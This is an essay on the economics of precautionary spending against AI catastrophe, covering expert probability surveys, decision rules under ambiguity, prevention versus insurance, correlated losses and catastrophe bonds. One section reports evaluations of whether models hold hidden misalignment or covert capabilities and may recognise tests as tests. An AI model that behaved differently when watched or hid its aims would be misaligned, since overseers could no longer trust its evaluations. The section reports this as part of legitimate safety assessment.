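# When precautionary spending on AI catastrophe is justified under deeply uncertain probabilities

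## The question and the uncertainty about the probability

Precautionary spending on AI catastrophe is whatever a society gives up now to reduce the chance that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. It can be money, such as research grants and inspectors' salaries, or computing power that a developer uses for safety tests instead of the next model. It can also be time, when a company or government delays releasing a system that is ready. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

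People who favour precautionary spending on AI catastrophe often call it insurance. A homeowner pays a premium every year against a fire that will probably never come, and they argue that humanity should likewise pay something against a disaster that may never come. Insurers can set the homeowner's premium because they have decades of records on fires. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and informed people give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. How much a society should spend depends heavily on which probability it believes, or on how it decides when it has no good grounds for believing any of them.

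### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne producer cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can count the breakage as an ordinary cost. Knight called such cases "risk". He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are no similar cases from which to estimate a frequency.

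Later writers have refined the vocabulary. Risk, in the strict sense, is uncertainty in which people know the probabilities of the outcomes or agree on them. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which several probabilities are defensible for the same event. Deep uncertainty is ambiguity so wide that experts agree neither on the probabilities nor on the model that should produce them. (In report titles and everyday phrases such as "AI risk", the word simply means danger.)

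Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the difference between risk and ambiguity changes how people choose. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its colour wins 100 dollars. When people can bet on either red or black, most choose red. When they can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow".

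No single probability for black can explain both choices. Preferring red in the first bet means treating black as less likely than red, so below one third. In the second bet, yellow wins either way, so the choice again depends only on whether black or red is more likely, and the same person now treats black as more likely than one third. Both times, the person chooses the bet with known odds, taking exactly 30 winning balls over anything from 0 to 60, then exactly 60 over anything from 30 to 90. Decision theorists have built formal models of this preference and still argue over whether it is a mistake or sensible caution.

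Ellsberg's urn is a mild case of uncertainty about probabilities. Everyone knows that it holds 90 balls, that at most 60 are black, and that the draw is fair. People dispute the equivalent of all three for AI catastrophe, which makes its probability deeply uncertain.

### How far the estimates spread

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the probability that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The group used four variants of the question, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* three had a median of 5% and one of 10%, so wording alone can double the typical answer. The choice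 of respondents matters more than the wording. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard put a version of the question to their audience beforehand, the median was between 40% and 60%, which mostly reflects who attends such events and is little evidence about AI itself.

Prominent individuals' estimates of the probability of AI "doom" span almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while other researchers say effectively zero. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean permanent disempowerment, so they are not all estimating the same thing.

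Forecasting tournaments fix the definitions and reward accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions, and paid them to argue with each other. The organisers hoped the two groups would converge, and *The Extinction Tournament* reports flatly that they didn't. On extinction from AI by 2100 the AI experts ended at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, figures that appear in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

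The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. In the 2026 wave, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate for a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

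| Forecasters | Event caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
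| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

The median expert's estimate for catastrophe is five times higher in the rapid world than in the slow one, so the dispute is partly about speed. But forecasters disagree even when they assume the same speed. In their written reasons, some expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before a tenth of humanity had died, and others did not.

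Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about the probability of harm short of extinction. In the 2026 wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In 2022, the superforecasters were less worried about extinction than the experts were. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about whether an accident can escalate to extinction.

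A broad definition of catastrophe can make probability estimates look more alarming than they are. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panellists see one another's answers and revise their own. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI danger at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes further precautions. The definition of "catastrophic" includes 100 billion dollars of damage, which a single severe hurricane can cause, and the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, so these estimates can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

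More polling might leave much of the uncertainty in place. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. So about half of the variation would remain even if the experts agreed. This result covers all the panel's questions about AI, most of which concern outcomes far less extreme than human extinction.

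### What inspection of the models can settle

Looking at the systems themselves might narrow the range better than asking people about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assesses the dangers of its own products. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, gives the likelihood of its central claims in words. Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment (aims their developers did not intend) that nobody has noticed. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests as tests more often than it believes and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that the rating for misalignment changed from "very low" in the previous edition to "low".

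METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the danger from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher danger. Their review was fairly light and used only the internal version of the report.

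In November METR published work based on much wider access, but the doubt remained. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

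These are about the best conditions for inspection that anyone outside an AI company has had, and they led to a judgment of "low" that covers only one company's models in one month. A spending decision has to cover models that do not exist yet. If today's reassurance rests mainly on the models' limited capability, it will weaken as capability grows, and the panel's rapid scenario will become the more relevant one.

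### Whether policy should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster can get a trustworthy probability from a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither, so in their view the published percentages are guesses stated with false precision. A forecaster's good general record does not make these estimates reliable, because nobody can check a forecaster's skill on events that are rare or have never happened. They also argued that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

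Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argued that governments can act on AI risk without knowing exact probabilities. They already do so for climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, and few people would want them to wait. Tokson also argued that the estimates have some basis, because an extinction scenario breaks into steps with partial precedents: AI surpasses human ability, people fail to align it with their interests, and the less capable species dies out. One can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results.

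The first reply is sound, though limited, but the second proves less than Tokson wants. Suppose a careful person can say only that each of the three steps has a probability between 20% and 60%, given the steps before it. The probability of all three then lies anywhere between 0.8% and 21.6%. This range excludes one in a million, but it does little to answer the complaint about unreliability. Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the chance at 10% or more, which matches the results for only one of the four question variants in the 2023 survey.

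A stronger reply is that nobody can avoid judging the probability. A government that would fund a programme if the chance of catastrophe were 5%, but declines to fund it, has acted as though the chance were lower, even if it never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend acting, through policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. This is reasonable advice for cheap measures with side benefits, such as better computer security. It doesn't help with an expensive programme whose only benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe. Such a programme does no good if the danger is negligible, so it always fails their test, and rejecting it for that reason amounts to siding with the low estimates.

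A government that declines to fund a precautionary programme may be judging more than the probability of catastrophe. It may doubt that the programme would work, or fear that it would backfire, for instance by concentrating the technology in a few hands. It may also think the money would do more good elsewhere. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who say that attention to speculative futures draws research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

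Neither side says much about the prevention efforts that survey estimates already assume. A survey answer of 5% includes the respondent's guess about how hard people will try to prevent the catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to fund a prevention programme instead needs the probability of catastrophe without that programme. An optimist's estimate of 1% does not justify inaction if it assumes that governments will act in time.

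### Present spending

Nobody publishes a full account of global spending on AI safety, and the reliable figures are small. The British government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest private funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Neither sum includes what AI companies pay their own safety teams.

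Spending on AI development is far larger. Stanford University's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI at 252 billion dollars for 2024. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a critic of Anthropic listed 500 billion dollars' worth of computing deals by that company alone, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that this was ordinary business. If spending on safety work outside the companies came to a billion dollars a year, well above the two grants combined, it would still equal only 0.4% of the 2024 investment figure and roughly 0.003% of United States GDP. Some economists recommend budgets of 1% of GDP or more, so the open question is whether to increase spending several hundredfold.

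### The shared example

A single numerical example can be used to compare decision rules. One unit is 1% of a year's GDP. A catastrophe, meaning extinction or something as bad for everyone alive, costs 12,000 units, or 120 years of GDP. This roughly matches valuing each American life at $10 million when output is about $85,000 per person. A prevention programme costs 2% of GDP a year for ten years, or 20 units in total. In the United States, the yearly cost would be about $600 billion, more than twice what companies worldwide invested in AI in 2024.

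The programme reduces the probability of catastrophe by a fifth, a fraction we call its effectiveness. Without the programme, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period it would protect may be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and competent people defend each estimate. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the example leaves out discounting, future generations and any harm the programme might do.

The expected gain is the probability times the effectiveness times the loss. At a probability of 1%, it is 0.01 × 0.2 × 12,000 = 24 units.

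| Probability without the programme | Expected gain (units) | Cost (units) | Net (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 20 | −17.6 |
| 1% | 24 | 20 | +4 |
| 10% | 240 | 20 | +220 |

The programme breaks even when probability × effectiveness × 12,000 equals 20, or when probability × effectiveness equals 1/600. If effectiveness is one fifth, the break-even probability is 1/120, or 0.83%.

That threshold falls between the experts' estimates. If the protection lasts until 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction gives a gain of 9 units, which is less than the programme costs, while the AI experts' 3% gives 72 units, which is far more. The same problem arises with a milder catastrophe. If one that kills a tenth of humanity causes a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 8.3%, which is between the 2026 panel's 2% for slow progress and its 10% for rapid progress.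 Verbal ratings do not help either, because "very unlikely" fairly describes both 0.1% and 1%, which lead to opposite decisions.

Uncertainty about how well the spending works matters as much as uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe, because the expected benefit depends on the product of the two. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute while unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. This calculation uses the 0.1% reduction in place of an estimate of the total risk, but nobody has measured that reduction either.

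In the shared example, spending the 20 units is justified at a 10% probability of catastrophe even if the programme removes only a sixtieth of the danger. At 1%, the programme has to remove at least a sixth. At 0.1%, no programme at this price is worth buying, because even removing the danger completely would gain only 12 units.

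## Insurance and prevention compared

The prevention programme in the shared example makes a catastrophe less likely but pays nobody if the catastrophe happens anyway. A fire policy pays the owner after a fire but doesn't change the chance of one. People call both insurance. The usual economic reason for buying a fire policy has to be modified before it applies to prevention, and it fails completely when the loss is extinction.

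### What a fire policy does

An insurance policy moves money between possible futures. Spence and Zeckhauser's *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action* describes insurance as an agreement, made before people know what will happen, that the lucky will give resources to the unlucky. An individual homeowner gives up the premium if there is no fire and receives a payment if there is one.

Suppose an owner has $400,000 and faces a 1% chance of a fire that would destroy $300,000 of it. The expected loss is $3,000. The owner will pay more than that for full insurance if an extra dollar matters more to them when they have less. Economists express this with a concave utility function, which rises with wealth but gets flatter.

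For example, if utility is the square root of wealth in thousands of dollars, the owner's utility is √400 = 20 without a fire and √100 = 10 after one. Without insurance, expected utility is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.9. A guaranteed wealth of 19.9² = 396.01 thousand dollars would give the same utility, so the owner would pay up to $3,990 for full cover. This is $990 more than the expected loss, which leaves room for an insurer's costs and profit.

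### Market insurance, loss reduction and prevention

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker compared market insurance with two things people can do for themselves. They can make a loss smaller (loss reduction) or less probable (prevention). Ehrlich and Becker called these self-insurance and self-protection.

Suppose the same owner can buy full insurance for $3,000, $1,500 sprinklers that would halve the damage from a fire, or $1,500 wiring that would halve the chance of one. The last column gives the guaranteed wealth that the owner would find as good as each option.

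| Purchase | Chance of fire | Wealth after a fire | Wealth without a fire | Equivalent guaranteed wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $396,010 |
| Full cover (market insurance) | 1% | $397,000 | $397,000 | $397,000 |
| Sprinklers (loss reduction) | 1% | $248,500 | $398,500 | $396,830 |
| New wiring (prevention) | 0.5% | $98,500 | $398,500 | $396,500 |

Average wealth is $397,000 in every row, so the differences in the last column come entirely from risk aversion. Sprinklers work like a small insurance policy, because they leave the owner with less money if there is no fire and more if there is one. The wiring lowers wealth by $1,500 whether or not there is a fire, and it is the only purchase that leaves the owner poorer after a fire than buying nothing. Ehrlich and Becker made this point when they wrote that prevention "does not redistribute income", and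 Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, treats their remark as the main clue to prevention's odd behaviour.

*Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) classifies firewalls, access controls and phishing training as prevention against cyberattacks, and backups, disaster recovery and incident response as loss reduction. Measures against AI catastrophe can be sorted in the same way. Alignment research, slower development and safety tests before release are prevention, while shelters, backups of essential systems and emergency response reduce the loss. Market insurance is unavailable because no insurer can spread a loss that strikes everyone at once. Countries already face this problem in defence, and *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to them.

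Whether a measure is insurance or prevention depends on which event counts as the loss. If the loss is an AI system escaping control, an emergency shutdown system is insurance because it reduces the damage. If the loss is human extinction, the same system is prevention because it makes extinction less likely. Likewise, a shelter that keeps ten thousand people alive reduces both the severity of a disaster and the probability of extinction.

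Chong points out that prevention and recovery cost more together than separately when they compete for the same staff and budget, and less when they share information and set-up costs. Both effects probably occur in AI safety. Researchers who understand how a model fails can help prevent the failure and plan the response, but the time they spend on one task is unavailable for the other.

Chong also shows how much the best plan for managing a risk without insurance depends on the way the risk is measured. Many financial firms use Value-at-Risk, the loss they are, say, 99% confident of not exceeding. At that level, a loss with a probability below 1% does not affect the measure, however large it is. A firm that put the probability of extinction at 0.1% would therefore count no loss to prevent. Under Value-at-Risk, the best plan is prevention alone, loss reduction alone or neither. Tail Value-at-Risk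 averages over the worst outcomes, so it reflects the size of such a loss and can favour combining prevention with loss reduction.

### Why more caution need not mean more prevention

A more risk-averse society should spend more on reducing the size of a potential loss, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that it should not always spend more on prevention. Their working paper, *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, became a journal article in 1985.

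Let w be a person's wealth, L the possible loss, e the amount they spend on prevention and p(e) the probability of the loss, which falls as e rises. Their expected utility is

p(e) × u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e).

They should go on spending until the benefit of the last dollar equals its cost:

Suppose a decision-maker with wealth w and utility function u spends e on prevention, which lowers the probability p(e) of a loss L. At an interior optimum, e satisfies −p′(e) × [u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p(e) × u′(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u′(w − e). The left side is the marginal gain in expected utility from making the loss less likely, and the right side is the marginal reduction in expected utility from having less wealth whether or not the loss occurs.

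The left side is the benefit, which is the fall in the probability of the loss times the difference in utility between escaping it and suffering it. The right side is the cost, which averages the usefulness of a dollar over both states because the person pays in both.

Now take a more risk-averse person, whose utility function v is a more sharply curved version of u. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so one can make v equal u at the two wealth levels that matter. The benefit is then the same for both people, and only the cost differs. Of two curves through the same two points, the more sharply curved one is steeper at the lower point and flatter at the upper one. A dollar is therefore worth more to the cautious person after a loss and less to them without one. At the amount the first person chose, the cautious person's net benefit from one more dollar of prevention is

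p × [u′(w − e − L) − v′(w − e − L)] + (1 − p) × [u′(w − e) − v′(w − e)].

The loss-state bracket is negative and the other is positive, so their sum can have either sign. Loss reduction has no such conflict, because a dollar spent on it leaves the person better off after a loss, when the cautious person values money more, and worse off only if no loss occurs, when they value it less.

Peter gives an example in which a cautious person would decline prevention. Someone with wealth of 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to cut the chance to 35%. The average and variance of wealth are the same either way, with an average of 135, but the worst outcome is 100 without prevention and 70 with it. A person with square-root utility declines, because their expected utility is 11.45 without prevention and 11.40 with it. Peter attributes such refusals to downside risk aversion, a particular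 dislike of risk at low levels of wealth.

A 65% chance of loss is far from the probabilities in dispute for AI. In the formula, p weights the negative bracket, so the conflict fades as the loss becomes less likely. Jullien, Salanié and Salanié proved in 1999 that risk aversion raises prevention exactly when the probability of loss is small enough, though Peter warns that the threshold depends on people's preferences and is hard to test. The house's 1% chance of fire appears to be well below that threshold. The new wiring was worth about $490 more to the risk-averse owner than to someone who cares only about averages. With standard utility functions of constant relative risk aversion, the coefficient would have to reach about 47 before the wiring became a bad purchase, and economists rarely use values above 10. Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result is therefore a weak objection to AI safety spending,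 unless a catastrophe would leave survivors so poor that they badly needed the money spent on prevention. The result still means that an appeal to caution can't replace an estimate of the probability.

Timing also matters, because a society pays for prevention years before the loss. In the two-period model that Georgescu and Lucia Casademunt (2017) start from in *Optimal prevention with possibilistic and mixed background risk*, the whole cost falls in the first period. The conflict remains if people can save, because the money they don't spend on prevention is still available after the loss. Hofmann and Peter, in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, found that the one-period results return once people can save. More risk aversion then always leads to more loss reduction, but it leads to more prevention only when the probability of loss is small enough.

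### Weitzman's argument for climate insurance

The most developed case for treating prevention as insurance comes from climate policy. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in 2012 that the main reason to keep greenhouse gas concentrations low is to insure against catastrophic warming. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. The concentration that governments aim for determines how probable each degree of long-run warming is.
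2. Scientists cannot rule out extreme warming, and its probability may fall only slowly as the temperature rises.
3. Damage at high temperatures may grow much faster than the quadratic formula in standard models implies.
4. A small chance of extreme warming can therefore account for a large share of the expected harm (without limit, in the special case that Weitzman called the dismal theorem).
5. A stricter target makes extreme warming less probable, and this protection can be worth more than it costs.

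None of these steps involves a payout. Weitzman admitted in a footnote that such measures were not quite insurance in the traditional sense, since they lower the probability of catastrophe and nobody restores the planet afterwards.

The steps about extreme harm apply fairly easily to AI, but the steps about the target do not. Climate scientists can relate tonnes of carbon dioxide to degrees of warming, with wide but published error bars. Nobody has a comparable curve relating research grants or months of delay to the probability of an AI catastrophe. In the shared example, the programme's assumed effectiveness takes the place of that curve.

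### The critics and the replies

A detailed attack on the insurance argument that circulates on energy-policy websites comes from Murphy, Michaels and Knappenberger (2016), a policy analysis arguing against a carbon tax for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *Examining Cato's Case Against a Carbon Tax* (Taylor, 2015) replied to an earlier version from 2015 on behalf of the Niskanen Center, which supports such a tax. Both organisations were campaigning, so their arguments should be judged on their merits.

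The Cato paper compares climate policy to an insurance offer that it doubts anyone would accept. A homeowner hears that arsonists may come in a few decades. Insurance would cost 5% of the homeowner's income every year until then and cover only part of the damage. The paper adds that real insurers know the odds and compete for customers, which keeps premiums reasonable, and that a real policy removes the financial risk.

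The objection that prevention pays no indemnity is correct, and Weitzman had already conceded it. That is a good reason to stop calling the spending "insurance", but not to reject it. New wiring pays no indemnity either, yet the owner in the example is right to buy it. A measure that removes only a fifth of the danger can still be worth buying if the price is low enough. Whether the homeowner should accept depends on how likely the arsonists are, which the story leaves out.

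The missing actuarial price is a more serious problem. Taylor replies that investors have to price risks they can't measure well, and that ignoring such risks would mean putting all one's money into shares. Taylor also quotes the economist Robert Pindyck, whose criticism of climate models the Cato authors had used to support their case. Pindyck thought the models were too weak to produce a reliable carbon price, but still described emissions cuts as "a form of insurance". He proposed starting with the US government's rough figure, $21 a ton and later $33, and adjusting it as knowledge improved.

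A government can act sensibly without an actuarial price, but it has no competing quotes to show when it is overpaying for an AI safety programme. A homeowner whose insurer asks for $10,000 to cover an expected loss of $3,000 can go to a competitor.

The Cato authors also object that Weitzman's reasoning would justify costly action against asteroids, engineered viruses and rogue AI, and they expected few readers to give up 5% of output for any of these. Taylor answers that Weitzman had given reasons for treating climate change as different in kind and size, and that an argument isn't wrong just because it also applies elsewhere. The second answer is the better one for AI. The objection defeats the claim that any catastrophe nobody can rule out deserves 5% of output, since five such catastrophes would take a quarter of output, but it doesn't count against comparing the expected gain with the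 cost for each danger.

A Cato Institute commentary that supports a carbon price rejects the label "insurance" because nobody can diversify climate risk away. It was responding to Litterman's *What is the Right Price for Carbon Emissions* (2013), which treats the question as a problem in risk management. Taylor reports that Litterman sees the lack of diversification as a reason to pay more. Shareholders demand a surprisingly large extra return over government bonds, which suggests that people dislike losing money when everyone else is losing it too.

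That reasoning works only if prevention is most valuable when people are poor, which may not be true of climate policy. *The climate beta* (Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, 2018) estimates that, over horizons of up to about a hundred years, cutting emissions brings the largest benefits in futures where people are rich, mainly because uncertainty about technological progress outweighs uncertainty about the climate. Cutting emissions therefore does not work as a hedge, and even adds to the risk that future generations bear. But the link between benefits and wealth raises the expected benefits by more than it raises the discount rate, so the cuts are worth more overall.

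AI may follow a similar pattern. The 2026 expert panel thought catastrophe was more likely under rapid AI progress, which could also speed up economic growth. Most of the benefit of prevention would then come in futures that would otherwise be very rich. Prevention would be a poor hedge against hard times, but it would protect more wealth.

### What a payout would be worth after extinction

Suppose an insurer could pay after an AI catastrophe. If a tenth of humanity had died, the survivors could use the money to rebuild, but after extinction it would be worth nothing. If people had permanently lost control to AI systems, the money's value would depend on whether those systems still let them own and buy things.

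Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, worked out how people should insure things that money cannot replace, such as a life or good health. They gave each person one utility function for wealth if the thing is kept and another if it is lost. If the premium equals the expected payout, the person should buy cover until an extra dollar is equally useful in both cases. This can mean little or no cover, even for something precious. For example, a household insures an earner's life for roughly the income it would lose, but it has no financial reason to insure the life of a dependent child, who matters far more to it than its house.

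Extinction is the limiting case, because extra money would then have no use. A rational person would not buy cover against it at any positive price, and would rather trade any claim to money after extinction for more money if humanity survives. Extinction insurance would have no customers even if an insurer had unlimited funds.

The lack of demand for cover does not mean that people place no value on survival. Cook and Graham distinguish the compensation that would make a person whole after a loss from the ransom they would pay to avoid it. For extinction no compensation is enough, so that figure is infinite. The ransom can't exceed what people own. Between the two lies the value of a small reduction in probability. If money cannot be moved between the two states, W is wealth, U the utility of survivors and D the utility of extinction, this value per unit of probability is

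[U(W) − D] / [(1 − p) × U′(W)].

The value of preventing a catastrophe is the utility at stake, converted into money at the rate that applies to survivors. This value is finite as long as the stakes are finite, and it doesn't depend on any payout. The 12,000 units in the shared example are a value of this kind because they are based on what living people would give up for a slightly smaller chance of death.

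Extinction also removes the conflict that Dionne and Eeckhoudt found. Nobody survives to be poorer for the spending, so the negative bracket in their formula disappears, leaving only the positive one. The calculation then has the same form as one in Peter's survey, in which a client pays a lawyer only if the case succeeds. A more risk-averse society should spend more on preventing extinction at any probability, provided the extinction would follow soon after the spending. If it came decades later, the people who died would have had less money in the meantime.

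When a catastrophe leaves survivors, the lack of an insurer can make prevention more valuable. Cook and Graham use Richard Zeckhauser's example of a town with one $10,000 fire a year and no fire insurance. The town would pay $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents the fire, because otherwise one household would bear the whole loss. If the townspeople could pool the loss, the engine would be worth only $10,000 to them.

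## Correlated losses and the missing insurer

Zeckhauser's town paid extra for its fire engine because the households could not share the cost of a fire. Insurers organise this kind of sharing, but it works only if most people in the pool escape the loss, and an AI catastrophe could hit almost everyone at once.

### Why pooling works and when it stops

Suppose an insurer sells n policies. The loss on each has the same variance s² (the average squared distance from the expected loss), and each pair of losses has the same correlation r. Independent losses have a correlation of 0, and losses that always strike together have a correlation of 1. The variance of the total loss is the n separate variances plus r × s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of policies. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

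[n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

As the insurer sells more policies, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change, so the variance never falls below r × s².

The homeowner with a 1% chance of losing $300,000 has an expected loss of $3,000, with a standard deviation of about $29,850. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy.

| Policies sold | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
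|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29,850 | $29,850 | $29,850 |
| 100 | $2,985 | $9,855 | $29,850 |
| 10,000 | $298 | $9,444 | $29,850 |
| 1,000,000 | $30 | $9,439 | $29,850 |

If fires are independent, an insurer with 10,000 customers can charge each a little over $3,000 and be almost sure of covering the claims. If the correlation between fires is 0.1, the average claim across even a million policies is about as unpredictable as the average across ten independent ones. If the correlation is 1, either every customer has a fire or none does, so selling more policies doesn't make the average claim any more predictable.

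A correlation of 0.1 is higher than it sounds. If each house in a pool has a 1% chance of burning, it means that once one house has burned, any other has about an 11% chance of burning too.

### Capital, reinsurance and ambiguity

Insurers can still cover correlated losses if they hold enough money in reserve, but holding that much is expensive. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, gives the example of an insurer with customers at 100 sites, each with a 5% chance of a hurricane in the coming year. Each customer pays a premium of 10% of the insured loss. The insurer collects enough to pay ten claims and expects five, so its expected profit is worth five claims.

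If the sites are independent, the chance of more than eleven claims is about 0.4%, so the insurer needs a reserve for one claim beyond its premiums. If a single storm hits either every site or none, the expected profit is the same, but there is a 5% chance of a hundred claims, so the insurer needs a reserve for ninety. If investors want a 10% yearly return for tying up that money, the reserve costs the equivalent of nine claims a year, which is more than the expected profit. The premium would have to rise to almost 14% of the insured loss, although the expected loss is still 5%.

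In the standard theory that Bradley describes, the insurer chooses an acceptable probability of ruin, κ, and holds just enough capital to keep the probability that claims exceed it at or below κ. The price of a new policy must cover its expected loss plus the cost of the extra capital it requires.

Like Value-at-Risk, this rule ignores any loss less likely than the threshold. A 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.14% a year, so with the 0.2% threshold in one of Bradley's examples, an insurer covering only that risk would hold no capital against it.

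Insurers themselves buy insurance from reinsurers. A reinsurer that covers both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Pakistan has a less correlated pool of risks than a local insurer. Reinsurance helps with AI losses confined to one industry or country, but not with a worldwide loss, because there is no unaffected region to balance it.

Ambiguity raises the price further, because insurers and reinsurers often charge extra when estimates are unreliable, and sometimes refuse to sell. Hurricanes are far better understood than AI catastrophes, yet Bradley reports that a 2007 assessment for Florida used 972 models, and that the main database of Atlantic hurricanes hitting the US coast holds only about 300 storms. Bradley proposes that an insurer first decide how confident it needs to be, with higher stakes calling for more confidence. The insurer would then take the smallest set of probability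 estimates that gives this confidence, work out a price from each, and charge at least the highest.

Two firms can gain from trade just because one is more averse to ambiguity. In Bradley's example, a cautious insurer looks at three models and needs $10 million in capital, while a reinsurer that trusts one of them needs $8 million for the same policies. The reinsurer can therefore take over part of the cover more cheaply.

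Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe may be too far apart for an insurer and a customer to agree on a price. Suppose a company wants a policy that pays $1 billion after an AI catastrophe, and competent forecasters put the probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The expected payout is between $1 million and $100 million. An insurer that wants to be confident of breaking even will charge at least $100 million, but a customer who believes the probability is 1% will consider $10 million fair. This ambiguity could prevent the sale even if the insurer had no other AI policies. Bradley concludes that some catastrophes may be uninsurable unless the public sector takes on part of the risk.

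### Catastrophe bonds and the pandemic of 2020

Catastrophe bonds raise money to cover losses before a disaster happens. Investors pay into a safe account and receive interest plus a premium. If a specified event occurs, some or all of their money goes to the organisation that bought the cover. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices. An AI catastrophe would probably hurt the rest of their portfolios too, so they would demand a higher return.

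The contract has to define the trigger, the event that releases the money. The trigger can be the buyer's actual loss, which takes time to establish and is open to dispute. It can also be a measurement such as wind speed, which is quicker to check but may not match the damage.

The World Bank tried the second kind for pandemics. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, so that poor countries would get money quickly in an outbreak. For a coronavirus, the cover would pay only after at least twelve weeks, and only if deaths had reached set levels in more than one country and the outbreak was still growing.

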